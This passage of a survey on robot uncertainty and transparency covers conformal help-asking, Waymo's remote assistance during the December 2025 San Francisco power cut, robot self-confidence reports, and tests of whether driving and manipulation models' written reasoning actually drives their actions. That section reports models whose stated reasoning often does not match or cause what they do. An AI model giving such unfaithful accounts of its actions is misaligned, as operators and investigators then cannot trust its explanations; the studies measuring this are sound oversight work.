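The percentages for clear tasks are consistent with KnowNo asking needlessly in 40 of 78 cases and introspective planning with a threshold doing so in 5 of 78. But when the latter method chose without help, it was still wrong more than a fifth of the time. The version without a conformal guarantee did much better than both.

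An engineer can also put an upper limit on that version's failure rate by testing it. It failed on 7 of the 200 tasks, so its true failure rate is below about 7%, with 95% confidence. This assumes that new tasks resemble the test tasks, but conformal prediction needs a similar assumption. A 7% limit is more useful than a guarantee that allows 15%. With the conformal threshold, however, an engineer can choose the target failure rate in advance and adjust it, even if the model scores options badly.

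Later work tries to reduce the number of questions without lowering the target. *CoFineLLM* (2025) retrains the language model to reduce the help rate, and reports large reductions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes over-asking to scores that conflate what the user wants with what the robot is about to do. Given an instruction to insert a block, its model first lists the possible intentions, such as the left or right hole, with a probability for each. It then judges how well each predicted outcome fits each intention. This lowered the help rate, and the set still usually contained the correct option.

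A question is also wasted if the answer doesn't help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) trains an alert policy on logs of exploring robots and the people who assisted them. One part of the network predicts how much new ground the robot will cover if a person steps in, and another predicts how well it will do alone, a comparison KnowNo doesn't make.

### A team that shares its helpers

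The number of possible joint plans grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot can choose among 28 actions, two robots have 784 combinations and fifteen have about 5 × 10²¹. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) avoids scoring these combinations by having the robots choose in turn. Each robot sees its teammates' earlier choices and gets its own set of options, so a person can see which robot needs help. Wang and colleagues calibrate on whole missions, so the success target applies to the team.

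In 110 simulated household missions with up to 15 robots, the method using GPT-3.5 produced correct plans 94.6% of the time with a 90% target and needed help with 4.4% of decisions. With a 95% target, 96.6% of plans were correct and it needed help with 8.1% of decisions. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker language model, the 95% target required help with 40% of decisions. In a separate test with two robots, a 90% target and Llama 3-8b, the method needed help with 8% of decisions, compared with 30% for a planner that scored every combination.

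Before turning to a person, an uncertain robot can also ask its team to choose again in a different order. In one mission, the first robot could not decide between going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, only the fridge remained as an option. Reordering resolved two of the five cases that Wang and colleagues tried. However, reordering adds no information about the scene, and repeating it until one option remains could favour answers that look certain by chance.

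A low rate of help requests per decision can still mean frequent interruptions. At the 4.4% rate, ten robots making five decisions each would average about two requests per mission. Like Ren and colleagues, Wang and colleagues assume perfect execution and faithful helpers. Neither group limits how many robots can ask at once.

### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Companies with driverless vehicles use remote assistance, in which people answer a vehicle's questions or confirm its choices without driving it. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each agent on duty.

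One agent can serve so many cars because no agent watches a particular car. In a February 2026 letter to US senator Edward Markey, Waymo says that a car sends a request to a shared pool of agents and usually gets an answer within seconds. The car keeps control of its driving while it waits, and it can reject the advice. Waymo also says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers.

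When all the agents are busy, a request does little harm if the car can resolve it alone, but it can do more harm if the car will not move until someone answers. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the senator that under its safety requirements, a truck should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds.

Trained helpers also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car could reject bad advice, but it had relied on incorrect information from a remote agent. The report also found that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Without that figure, outsiders cannot work out how many agents a fleet needs.

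### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to cross and waited for the response. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

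Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. The company detected dark traffic signals from about noon and reported no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

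Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside assistance. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on autonomously. In the rest, at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA also reports "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

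Waymo says some of the stops were caused by heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour or routine situations such as a crowded merge, rather than by dark signals. It also says it can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help it received. On the same day, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

The 96% figure does not measure how much disruption the stops caused, because a car that drove on after three minutes counts the same as one that drove on after an hour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

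*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car delayed a public transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

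The backlog at 5 pm does not explain all the incidents. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to make room for other units. Most of the reported incidents came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended rides, which did not immediately clear its cars from the streets.

During the power cut, emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58% more. When Waymo's agents could not keep up with the stopped cars, police, firefighters and dispatchers had to do some of the work while also responding to the power cut.

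### How many helpers a fleet needs

This illustration does not use Waymo's actual request rates. Suppose 800 cars each send one help request an hour, and each request takes one minute of a person's attention. That is 800 minutes of work per hour, enough to keep 13 people fully occupied. If each car sends six requests an hour, the same fleet needs 80 people.

On a normal day, requests for help come at different times for unrelated reasons. If they are independent, 20 people can answer about 94% of them immediately, so a large fleet can share a small pool of helpers. A power cut removes that independence because hundreds of cars reach unlit traffic lights in the same hour.

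Suppose the 20 people are still on duty when the cars start needing help after every 10 minutes of driving, and each car stands still until it gets an answer. At first, 80 requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer 20. After half an hour, more than 500 of the 800 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at 580 because waiting cars make no new requests. Each car then spends 10 minutes driving, 29 minutes waiting and 1 minute getting help. Doubling the staff to 40 still leaves 360 cars waiting.

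An operator could not detect this problem from a guarantee like KnowNo's, which limits how often a robot ends up with the wrong plan but assumes that a helper is free and sets no limit on the wait. The rate of help requests on ordinary days is also a poor predictor of the rate during a power cut, when every robot is in an unusual situation at once. To decide how many helpers it needs, an operator has to estimate how many vehicles a single event could affect and how many of their requests would leave a vehicle stopped while it waits.

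Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that the order in which agents answer requests matters too. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping the car at the back of a jam would achieve nothing until the one in front moved. Software that treats each request as independent may answer them in the wrong order. Smith also notes that if the power cut had disabled wireless communication, the agents could not have helped the cars, however many were on duty.

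#### What Waymo changed

Waymo said in its filing that it has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. At the March hearing, Waymo said it had also increased training for its emergency hotline staff and created a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

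Marking a region should help much more than adding staff, because one person can answer the same question for every car in the area. In the illustration, reducing requests from six an hour to one brings the number of people needed from 80 back down to 13. But people then check fewer crossings. Whether this makes the crossings more dangerous depends on how often an agent's answer changed what the car would have done. Senator Markey asked Waymo for that proportion, and the company did not provide it.

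The blackout marker also covers only one shared cause. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets during a November storm, and Waymo paused its service again. Confirming that a street is flooded does not get a car through it, so an operator may need to keep cars out of the area or have crews ready to retrieve them.

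San Francisco has asked state regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet. It also wants companies to test these plans with city agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then on the road if the agencies request it. An operator could start by using its own logs to simulate every car in one district requesting help at once, and count how many would block a street.

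## Reporting internal state to operators and investigators

Someone who answers a robot's request for help needs to know what the robot has perceived, what it plans to do and how likely the plan is to work. A patient in the same room as the robot needs simpler information, and an investigator months later needs far more detail.

### What each audience needs

An operator mainly needs a forecast to decide, before a task, whether to send the robot and, during the task, whether to take over. The forecast has to be short enough for the operator to absorb while doing other work.

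Bystanders and patients usually have no screen and no training. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft transparency standard that covers them. Its lowest level requires a robot to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add warnings and information about what the robot records. In one example, a hospital cleaning robot uses lights and sounds to show what it is doing. Someone who depends on a care robot may want more, such as an answer to "what would you do if I fell down?" People also infer a lot from how a robot moves.

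An investigator needs to find causes and has months to do it, so a short, plausible, but wrong account can do more harm than a long raw log. The draft standard defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient.

### Stating the odds before a task

Much of the work on reports before a task comes from the University of Colorado Boulder, where a 2016 master's thesis by Aitken and later work by Israelsen and Ahmed developed factorized machine self-confidence. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, divide a robot's confidence into five factors:

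- whether its version of the task matches what the supervisor wants
- how well its model predicts the world
- how good its plan is, given limited computing time
- how likely the plan is to produce the required outcome
- how its earlier attempts went

They concentrate on the quality of the plan and the likely outcome, because these are the easiest to quantify. To assess the outcome, the robot simulates its plan many times and gives each run a score z. It then compares the scores with the lowest acceptable score, g:

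ratio = (sum of (z − g)^α over runs above g) / (sum of (g − z)^α over runs below g).

If α is 0, the ratio is the odds of success. If α is 1, runs count more the further they are from g, so a severe failure counts more than a narrow one.

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, used a robot that loses 1 point per move, gains 100 for reaching its goal and loses 100 for falling into a crater. Suppose that in 100 simulated runs, it reaches the goal 50 times after 20 moves (80 points) and 30 times after 40 moves (60 points), and falls into a crater 20 times after 10 moves (−110 points). A ratio r can be put on a scale from −1 to 1 by calculating (r − 1)/(r + 1). With the verbal labels that Conlon and colleagues used, the reports would be:

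| Required score | α | Ratio | Value on the scale | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reach the goal) | 0 | 80/20 = 4 | 0.60 | good |
| 0 (reach the goal) | 1 | 5,800/2,200 = 2.6 | 0.45 | good |
| 70 (reach the goal within 30 moves) | 0 | 50/50 = 1 | 0 | fair |
| 70 (reach the goal within 30 moves) | 1 | 500/3,900 = 0.13 | −0.77 | very bad |

The same robot with the same plan can therefore report anything from "good" to "very bad", depending on what the supervisor requires and how heavily the formula weights disasters. The labels are also coarse. With α at 0, "good" covers any chance of success from 62.5% to 87.5%, and a robot reporting "very good" could still fall into a crater one time in eight. Where a failure could injure someone, the supervisor should see the number as well as the label.

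Simulating 100 runs isn't enough to estimate the risk of rare accidents. Even if none of the runs fails, the true failure rate could be about 3%. The simulations also use the robot's own model, so a crater missing from its map will not affect the report.

A poor predicted outcome can have more than one cause. Israelsen and colleagues describe a case in which the predicted outcome was the worst possible because the planner had run out of computing time, but it looked the same as the prediction for a very hard route. They recommend reporting the quality of the plan along with the likely outcome. A supervisor could then give the planner more time instead of cancelling the task.

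#### Checking the reports

DARPA, the US defence research agency, asked research teams in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme to define measures for judging a robot's reports about itself. According to Israelsen and colleagues, these included whether a report covers everything that affects performance, describes each influence correctly and predicts performance accurately, and whether the robot then performs at the stated level.

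The Brier score, one measure of predictive accuracy, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of success and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose a robot states 80% before every task but succeeds only half the time. Its Brier score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34, compared with 0.25 if it had stated 50%. Lower is better, but a low score doesn't mean the robot is good at the task. A robot that states 0% before every task and always fails has a perfect score of 0.

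### Whether the reports help people

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people each supervised a simulated truck delivering doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tried to intercept it. Participants saw a map and decided whether to authorize or cancel each delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling and lost much more if the gang caught the truck. Those who received reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the plan completed more deliveries on average than the other groups and trusted the truck slightly more.

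Conlon and colleagues let 155 people switch between driving a simulated robot themselves and having it drive itself. The robot displayed its confidence before some tasks but not others. For some participants, this confidence label was chosen at random.

Participants had fewer failures with genuine reports than with no reports. The researchers call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their published test statistic implies a value of about 0.15. Participants also abandoned more tasks when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been cancellations instead, which is often the right result when the robot would otherwise be lost in a crater.

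The random reports are more worrying because people tended to take over when the stated confidence was low and leave the robot alone when it was high, whether or not the report was accurate. An inaccurate report could therefore be worse than none, so a developer should check a robot's predictions against outcomes before displaying them.

A report made before a task can also go out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a system that uses a quick statistical test to compare the robot's observations with its model's predictions, and reassesses the robot's confidence only when the two differ enough. This avoids running a full set of simulations at every step, but detecting a change still depends on the model.

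Training can also help people judge when to rely on a robot. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which some participants learned in advance which materials in the environment impaired a robot's performance. These participants were more likely to rely on the robot appropriately, agreeing with it more often where those materials were absent. Knowing which conditions impair a robot may be more useful than a single confidence figure, because people can apply that knowledge to situations the robot fails to recognize.

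### Plans, reasons and uncertainty during a task

Chen and colleagues' situation-awareness-based transparency model divides the information an operator might need during a task into three levels. In *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, Alonso and de la Puente (2018) trace the model to Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what comes next. The invented messages below apply the three levels to the Uber car in Tempe.

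| Level | What the interface conveys | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals, plan and progress | Object 350 feet ahead; keeping lane and speed |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the behaviour, and its limitations | Treating the object as stationary, but its label keeps changing |
| 3 | Predictions and the probability of success or failure | One in five chance that the object enters this lane |

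The car operator's tablet showed only part of the first level. Adding the other two levels might not have helped, because she was looking at her phone and five seconds is too short to study three lines of text. In a case like this, the prediction would have to trigger a sound early enough for the operator to look up and brake.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviews 17 experiments with such displays. Nine measured situation awareness, which either improved or stayed the same. It improved for people who monitored a robot moving through an urban area with a squad, and for people who planned missions for a crewed helicopter working with uncrewed aircraft. In both cases, the fuller displays added information about uncertainty and other things, such as hazards or the system's reasons, so the improvement can't be credited to the uncertainty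 information alone.

The helicopter study measured awareness by pausing the simulation and asking questions with known answers. A study of nuclear control room operators also found an improvement, but it used a questionnaire in which people rated their own awareness. The difference matters because a clear display can make people feel better informed when they aren't. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model, and list this among the risks of transparency.

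An operator with several robots also has less attention for each. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes simulated surveillance missions in which one person controlled four vehicles. The operator's workload was above the acceptable limit for most of the mission, and performance suffered, especially when the operator had to communicate. The paper also cites research in which operators neglected to monitor automated systems while busy with an unrelated task. For a fleet, it probably makes sense to show the first level for every robot and the other two only for a robot that needs a decision.

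### Explaining failures from the robot's log

After a failure, an operator may want a plain-language explanation of what went wrong. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) presents a system that produces one. It condenses the robot's images, sounds and other sensor data into a summary with several layers of detail, so the model doesn't have to search the whole log at once, then questions a large language model about the summary step by step. A planner can then use the explanation to correct the failure and finish the task. REFLECT outperformed several simpler versions and alternatives on a set of simulated and real failures.

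*I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) presents RONAR, which selects key events and narrates them as the robot works. The paper compares RONAR with REFLECT, among other methods, on how often the explanation of a failure matches the true cause. The robot had no microphone, so REFLECT ran without sound. This may have put it at a disadvantage, because sound can reveal events that a camera misses, such as an object falling behind a counter.

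Both systems describe only the robot's observable behavior. If a gripper closes just short of a bowl, the log can show that it missed, and a language model can explain this correctly. Before trying to fix the problem, though, an engineer would need to know whether the error was in the policy's estimate of the bowl's position or in its timing of the grip, and the log can't show this.

### Whether the stated reason drove the action

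Some VLAs write their reasoning before they act, but that reasoning may not explain the action. A driving model might write that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, yet it could have slowed down without that reason. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selected the action.

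#### Changing the text and watching the car

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving VLAs by replacing their reasoning while keeping the camera images the same. They measured how far the planned path moved on average when, for example, "nudge left" was changed to "nudge right". Any new wording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the shift caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

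They also checked whether the original path ended on the side stated in the original reasoning. The percentages for text changes below are calculated from their published distances.

| Model and data set | Largest effect of changing the meaning, as a share of blanking the cameras | Effect of deleting the text | Path ends on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8% | 19% | 187 of 202 |
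| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10% | 26% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 4% | 7% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 15% | 7% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19% | 0.2% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text accurately predicts where the car will go, but changing the text's meaning has little effect on the path. Whether there is any text affects AutoVLA's driving more than what the text means. An operator could therefore use the text to anticipate a turn, but an investigator should not treat it as the cause of the turn.

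Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to changes in meaning, but its stated direction matches its path slightly less often than it would by chance. This result may understate its reliability, because many of its statements describe a small nudge around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right of where it was heading. However, for both Alpamayo models, the paths after "left" and "right" ended in almost the same place. The medians were 1 cm apart for Alpamayo-1.5 and 27 cm apart for Alpamayo-R1, compared with about 7 metres for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

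Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object that a model had given as its reason. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which is encouraging, but the new path did not always match the manoeuvre described in that reasoning.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5's path did not measurably respond to inserted reasoning in any test, even when the text called for emergency braking or sharp acceleration. This conflicts with the result above, possibly because the researchers inserted different texts in different ways. Both results indicate that the camera images and the car's recent motion influence the path much more than the reasoning text does.

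#### Correcting the text

If reasoning drives the action, correcting a mistake in the reasoning should improve the action. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUST, a program that predicts whether a VLA's reasoning will be correct before the VLA finishes writing it. When TRUST predicts an error, it steers the choice of the next words. With Alpamayo-1.5, this raised the share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct from 75.9% to 90.0%.

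The effect on driving is less clear. Karnik and colleagues report that with TRUST, collisions fell by 30%, from 46 to 32, in 300 difficult simulated drives. They had chosen these drives because the uncorrected model strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded route. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, so in the other 588 they rose from 98 to 104. Drives selected because they went badly tend to go better when repeated, which could explain part of the improvement. However, another correction method left collisions at 46 in the same 300 drives, so TRUST may really help in difficult scenes.

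Karnik and colleagues also looked at whether the car slows down after its reasoning mentions braking. With TRUST, the number of such statements in the difficult drives rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed that followed them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s. If these are sums over all the statements, the car with TRUST slowed by only about 0.004 m/s per statement, so a passenger who read "slow down" could not count on feeling the car brake.

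TRUST did not have this benefit for DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm. In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) had warned that reasoning may only imitate the style of its training examples unless training links it to success, and they used reinforcement learning to create that link. TRUST raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 simulated attempts stayed at about 78% to 79%.

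When DeepThinkVLA's original reasoning included a plan to grasp or release something, the gripper moved that way in the next ten steps only 9.0% of the time. It moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and otherwise hardly moved. Some of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the arm may still have been approaching the object. The opposite movements are less likely to be harmless. After a stated plan to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

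In another test with 100 attempts, Karnik and colleagues replaced all of the reasoning or removed it. The success rate was 86% with the original reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences could all be due to chance, but the test could have missed a real effect of up to about 10 percentage points.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on tasks where only language determines the goal. When the instruction was wrong, supplying the model with correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points. The likely explanation is that the reasoning text matters much more when the camera images leave the goal open than when they already determine it. A model may therefore pass a test of faithfulness in one kind of task and fail it in another.

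#### Training for consistency

Foutter and colleagues tested Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check five links, including whether the description fits the scene, the justification follows from the description, and the path carries out the stated decision. Rewarding a driving model for passing these checks improved its consistency by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between reasoning and action. The model was also 1.6 times as responsive to changes to a scene as an existing model.

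A model whose reasoning fully determines its action would provably pass all these checks if the critic were perfect. But passing them doesn't prove that the reasoning determined the action, because a model could choose its action some other way and still write a consistent explanation. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a method for reducing the mismatch between plan and action, which picks from the possible actions the one whose outcome best fits the written plan. This helps an operator predict the robot's behavior from the plan, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that plan.

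Anyone relying on a robot's written reasons should ask how often its actions match the text and how much they change when someone edits the text. A good result on the first measure is enough for operators, but investigators need good results on both.

### Reading the policy's internal features

Another approach is to ignore the text and examine the calculation. A VLA represents far more facts than any of its layers has numbers, so each number mixes parts of many facts. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, separate them with a sparse autoencoder. This network rewrites the layer's output x as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at once. Training minimizes

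‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths),

where x̂ is the output rebuilt from the features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

The system, called MIND, then names features after facts from a fixed list, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A feature keeps its name only if, in attempts not used to choose the name, the fact is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active.

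To check whether the policy uses a feature, Ahmed and colleagues held the feature at a high value while a simulated robot worked. With OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion features, and the share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. With π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction, even though the feature correctly predicted the direction during normal operation. A name that accurately describes a feature can therefore mislead someone who tries to use that feature to control the robot.

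MIND's alarm adds up weighted measurements of the named features, such as how long each has been active, so the score splits exactly into a contribution from each feature. Suppose a score is 3 points above normal, with 1.8 of them because "gripper closing next" came on early and 0.9 because "bowl grasped" never came on. A language model turns these contributions into a short note, for example, that the policy chose to close the gripper too soon, when it did not yet represent the bowl as in reach.

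The alarm based on named features did about as well as one that used the layer's full output. The table gives AUROC and, in brackets, the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm.

| Test | Full output | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, simulated goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
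| π0.5, real robot with pot and stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot stacking cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

On the real robot, the margins of error for both alarms include 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. A variant of the alarm caught 8 of 11 failures in the stove task and raised one false alarm.

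The written notes performed much worse than the alarm. They identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, a third of the simulated π0.5 failures and 3 of 8 scorable failures on the real stove task. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well in simulation. The language model mostly reported the feature record correctly, since 85% to 89% of its answers about the OpenVLA attempts agreed with it, but the record lacked the facts needed to tell some failures apart.

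The features are therefore more useful to an engineer than to an operator at present. They give a better-tested account of what the policy represented than its written reasoning does, at least for OpenVLA in simulation, but an operator who acted on the notes would usually try to fix the wrong problem.

### Recording for investigators

An investigator can examine a robot's internal state only if the robot recorded it. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* gives the principle behind the proposal, which is that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a decision, especially one that caused harm.

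The draft that became the IEEE 7001 standard defines levels of transparency that an assessor can check. It has separate scales for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. Winfield and colleagues summarize two of these scales for robots as follows.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
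| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualizing the log |

Each investigator level includes the ones below it. A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for only one of the five groups, so a manufacturer could truthfully claim compliance for a robot that comes with a manual and records nothing. A buyer should ask which level the robot reaches for each group. The right level depends on the risk. For the example hospital cleaning robot, Winfield and colleagues consider level 3 enough for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

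Recording more also reduces privacy, since a robot in a home or hospital may film people who never agreed to it. The cleaning robot's specification therefore excludes personal data from its log. Excluding personal data is harder for a robot that uses cameras to avoid people, because the images an investigator most needs are likely to show the person who was hurt.

Uber's log in Tempe included the changing labels and predicted paths, much of the information that level 4 requires. A VLA has no such list of labels. Its developer could store the written reasoning instead and appear to reach level 4, even if that reasoning had little to do with the action. The draft's definition of transparency rules this out because it requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the action. An assessor would have to test the reasoning by editing it, as Manalu and colleagues did, rather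 than just check that the log contains some.

The working group that wrote the draft disagreed about whether a robot should explain its decisions at all, since an explanation is an interpretation and can add errors. It is safer to record enough to repeat the decision: the exact camera images and other inputs, the instruction, the version of the policy, and any random noise it started from. Investigators could then erase a pedestrian from the images or change the instruction, run the policy again, and see whether the robot would have acted differently.

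## Moving so that people can read the robot's intent

People near a robot use its movement to predict what it will do next, but the shortest path to a goal often doesn't make clear which goal the robot is heading for. Roboticists have therefore developed ways to plan movements that people can interpret, including movements that show when a robot is stuck or unsure.

### Predictable and legible movement

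Suppose a robot reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. An observer who knows the goal expects the hand to go straight there, so the straight path is predictable. An observer who doesn't know the goal learns little from that path at first, because the hand is approaching both cups. If the hand swings out to the right first, this observer can rule out the left cup sooner, so the curved path is more legible, though less predictable.

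Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, treat predictability as an inference from the goal to the movement, and legibility as an inference from the movement to the goal. Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost C rises. After the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer gives each possible goal G the probability

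P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

V_G is the lowest cost of reaching goal G from a given point, and P(G) is how likely G seemed beforehand. The cost so far, C(S→Q), is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. If the goals seemed equally likely at first, only V_G(S) − V_G(Q) matters, which is how much closer the hand has come to each goal.

The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal G*, with more weight on the early part:

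legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

A common weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement.

### Why a detour helps early on

Put the cups 40 cm in front of the hand, one 5 cm to the left and one 5 cm to the right. Let the cost be the path length in centimetres. After 10 cm on the straight path to the right cup, the hand is 10 cm closer to that cup and 9.59 cm closer to the other. The observer gives the right cup a probability of

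1/(1 + e^−(10 − 9.59)) = 60%.

If the hand instead moves its first 10 cm at 30 degrees to the right, it gets 8.97 cm closer to the right cup but only 7.41 cm closer to the left one. The probability is then 83%. From there the hand can go straight ahead to the cup.

| Distance travelled | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 60% | 83% |
| 20 cm | 77% | 90% |
| 30 cm | 96% | 98% |

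Weighting the three rows 3, 2 and 1 gives a legibility of 0.72 for the straight path and 0.88 for the other path, which is only 1 cm longer. Nearly all the benefit comes in the first half of the reach.

The calculation assumes that the observer considers the same possible goals as the robot's planner. Exaggerating the motion makes the robot's intent harder to read when the motion points towards something the planner ignored. Suppose there is a third cup 10 cm further to the right, which the planner leaves out because the robot never uses it. After 10 cm of the swing to the right, an observer who considers all three cups gives the third cup a probability of 66% and the true goal only 28%, compared with 42% for the true goal if the robot had taken the straight path.

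Legibility also depends on where the observer is. Someone sitting at the right-hand end of the table sees one cup behind the other, and the swing comes towards them, which makes it hard to judge. In a crowd, people watch from several sides, and a curve that helps one of them may mislead another. A planner that maximizes legibility may also take the robot closer to an obstacle than people expect, to show which of two goals it is heading for.

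### What observers infer in experiments

Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored zero for a wrong answer, and more for a right answer the earlier they gave it. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The difference is real but small, because the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

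Other participants rated how well each path matched what they expected. The predictable path scored higher for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. The researchers then asked five more people what path they expected HERB to take, and each gave a different one. One thought HERB's hand was so big that reaching straight ahead would knock over the other object. A planner with a single definition of efficiency can't match everyone's expectations of an unfamiliar robot.

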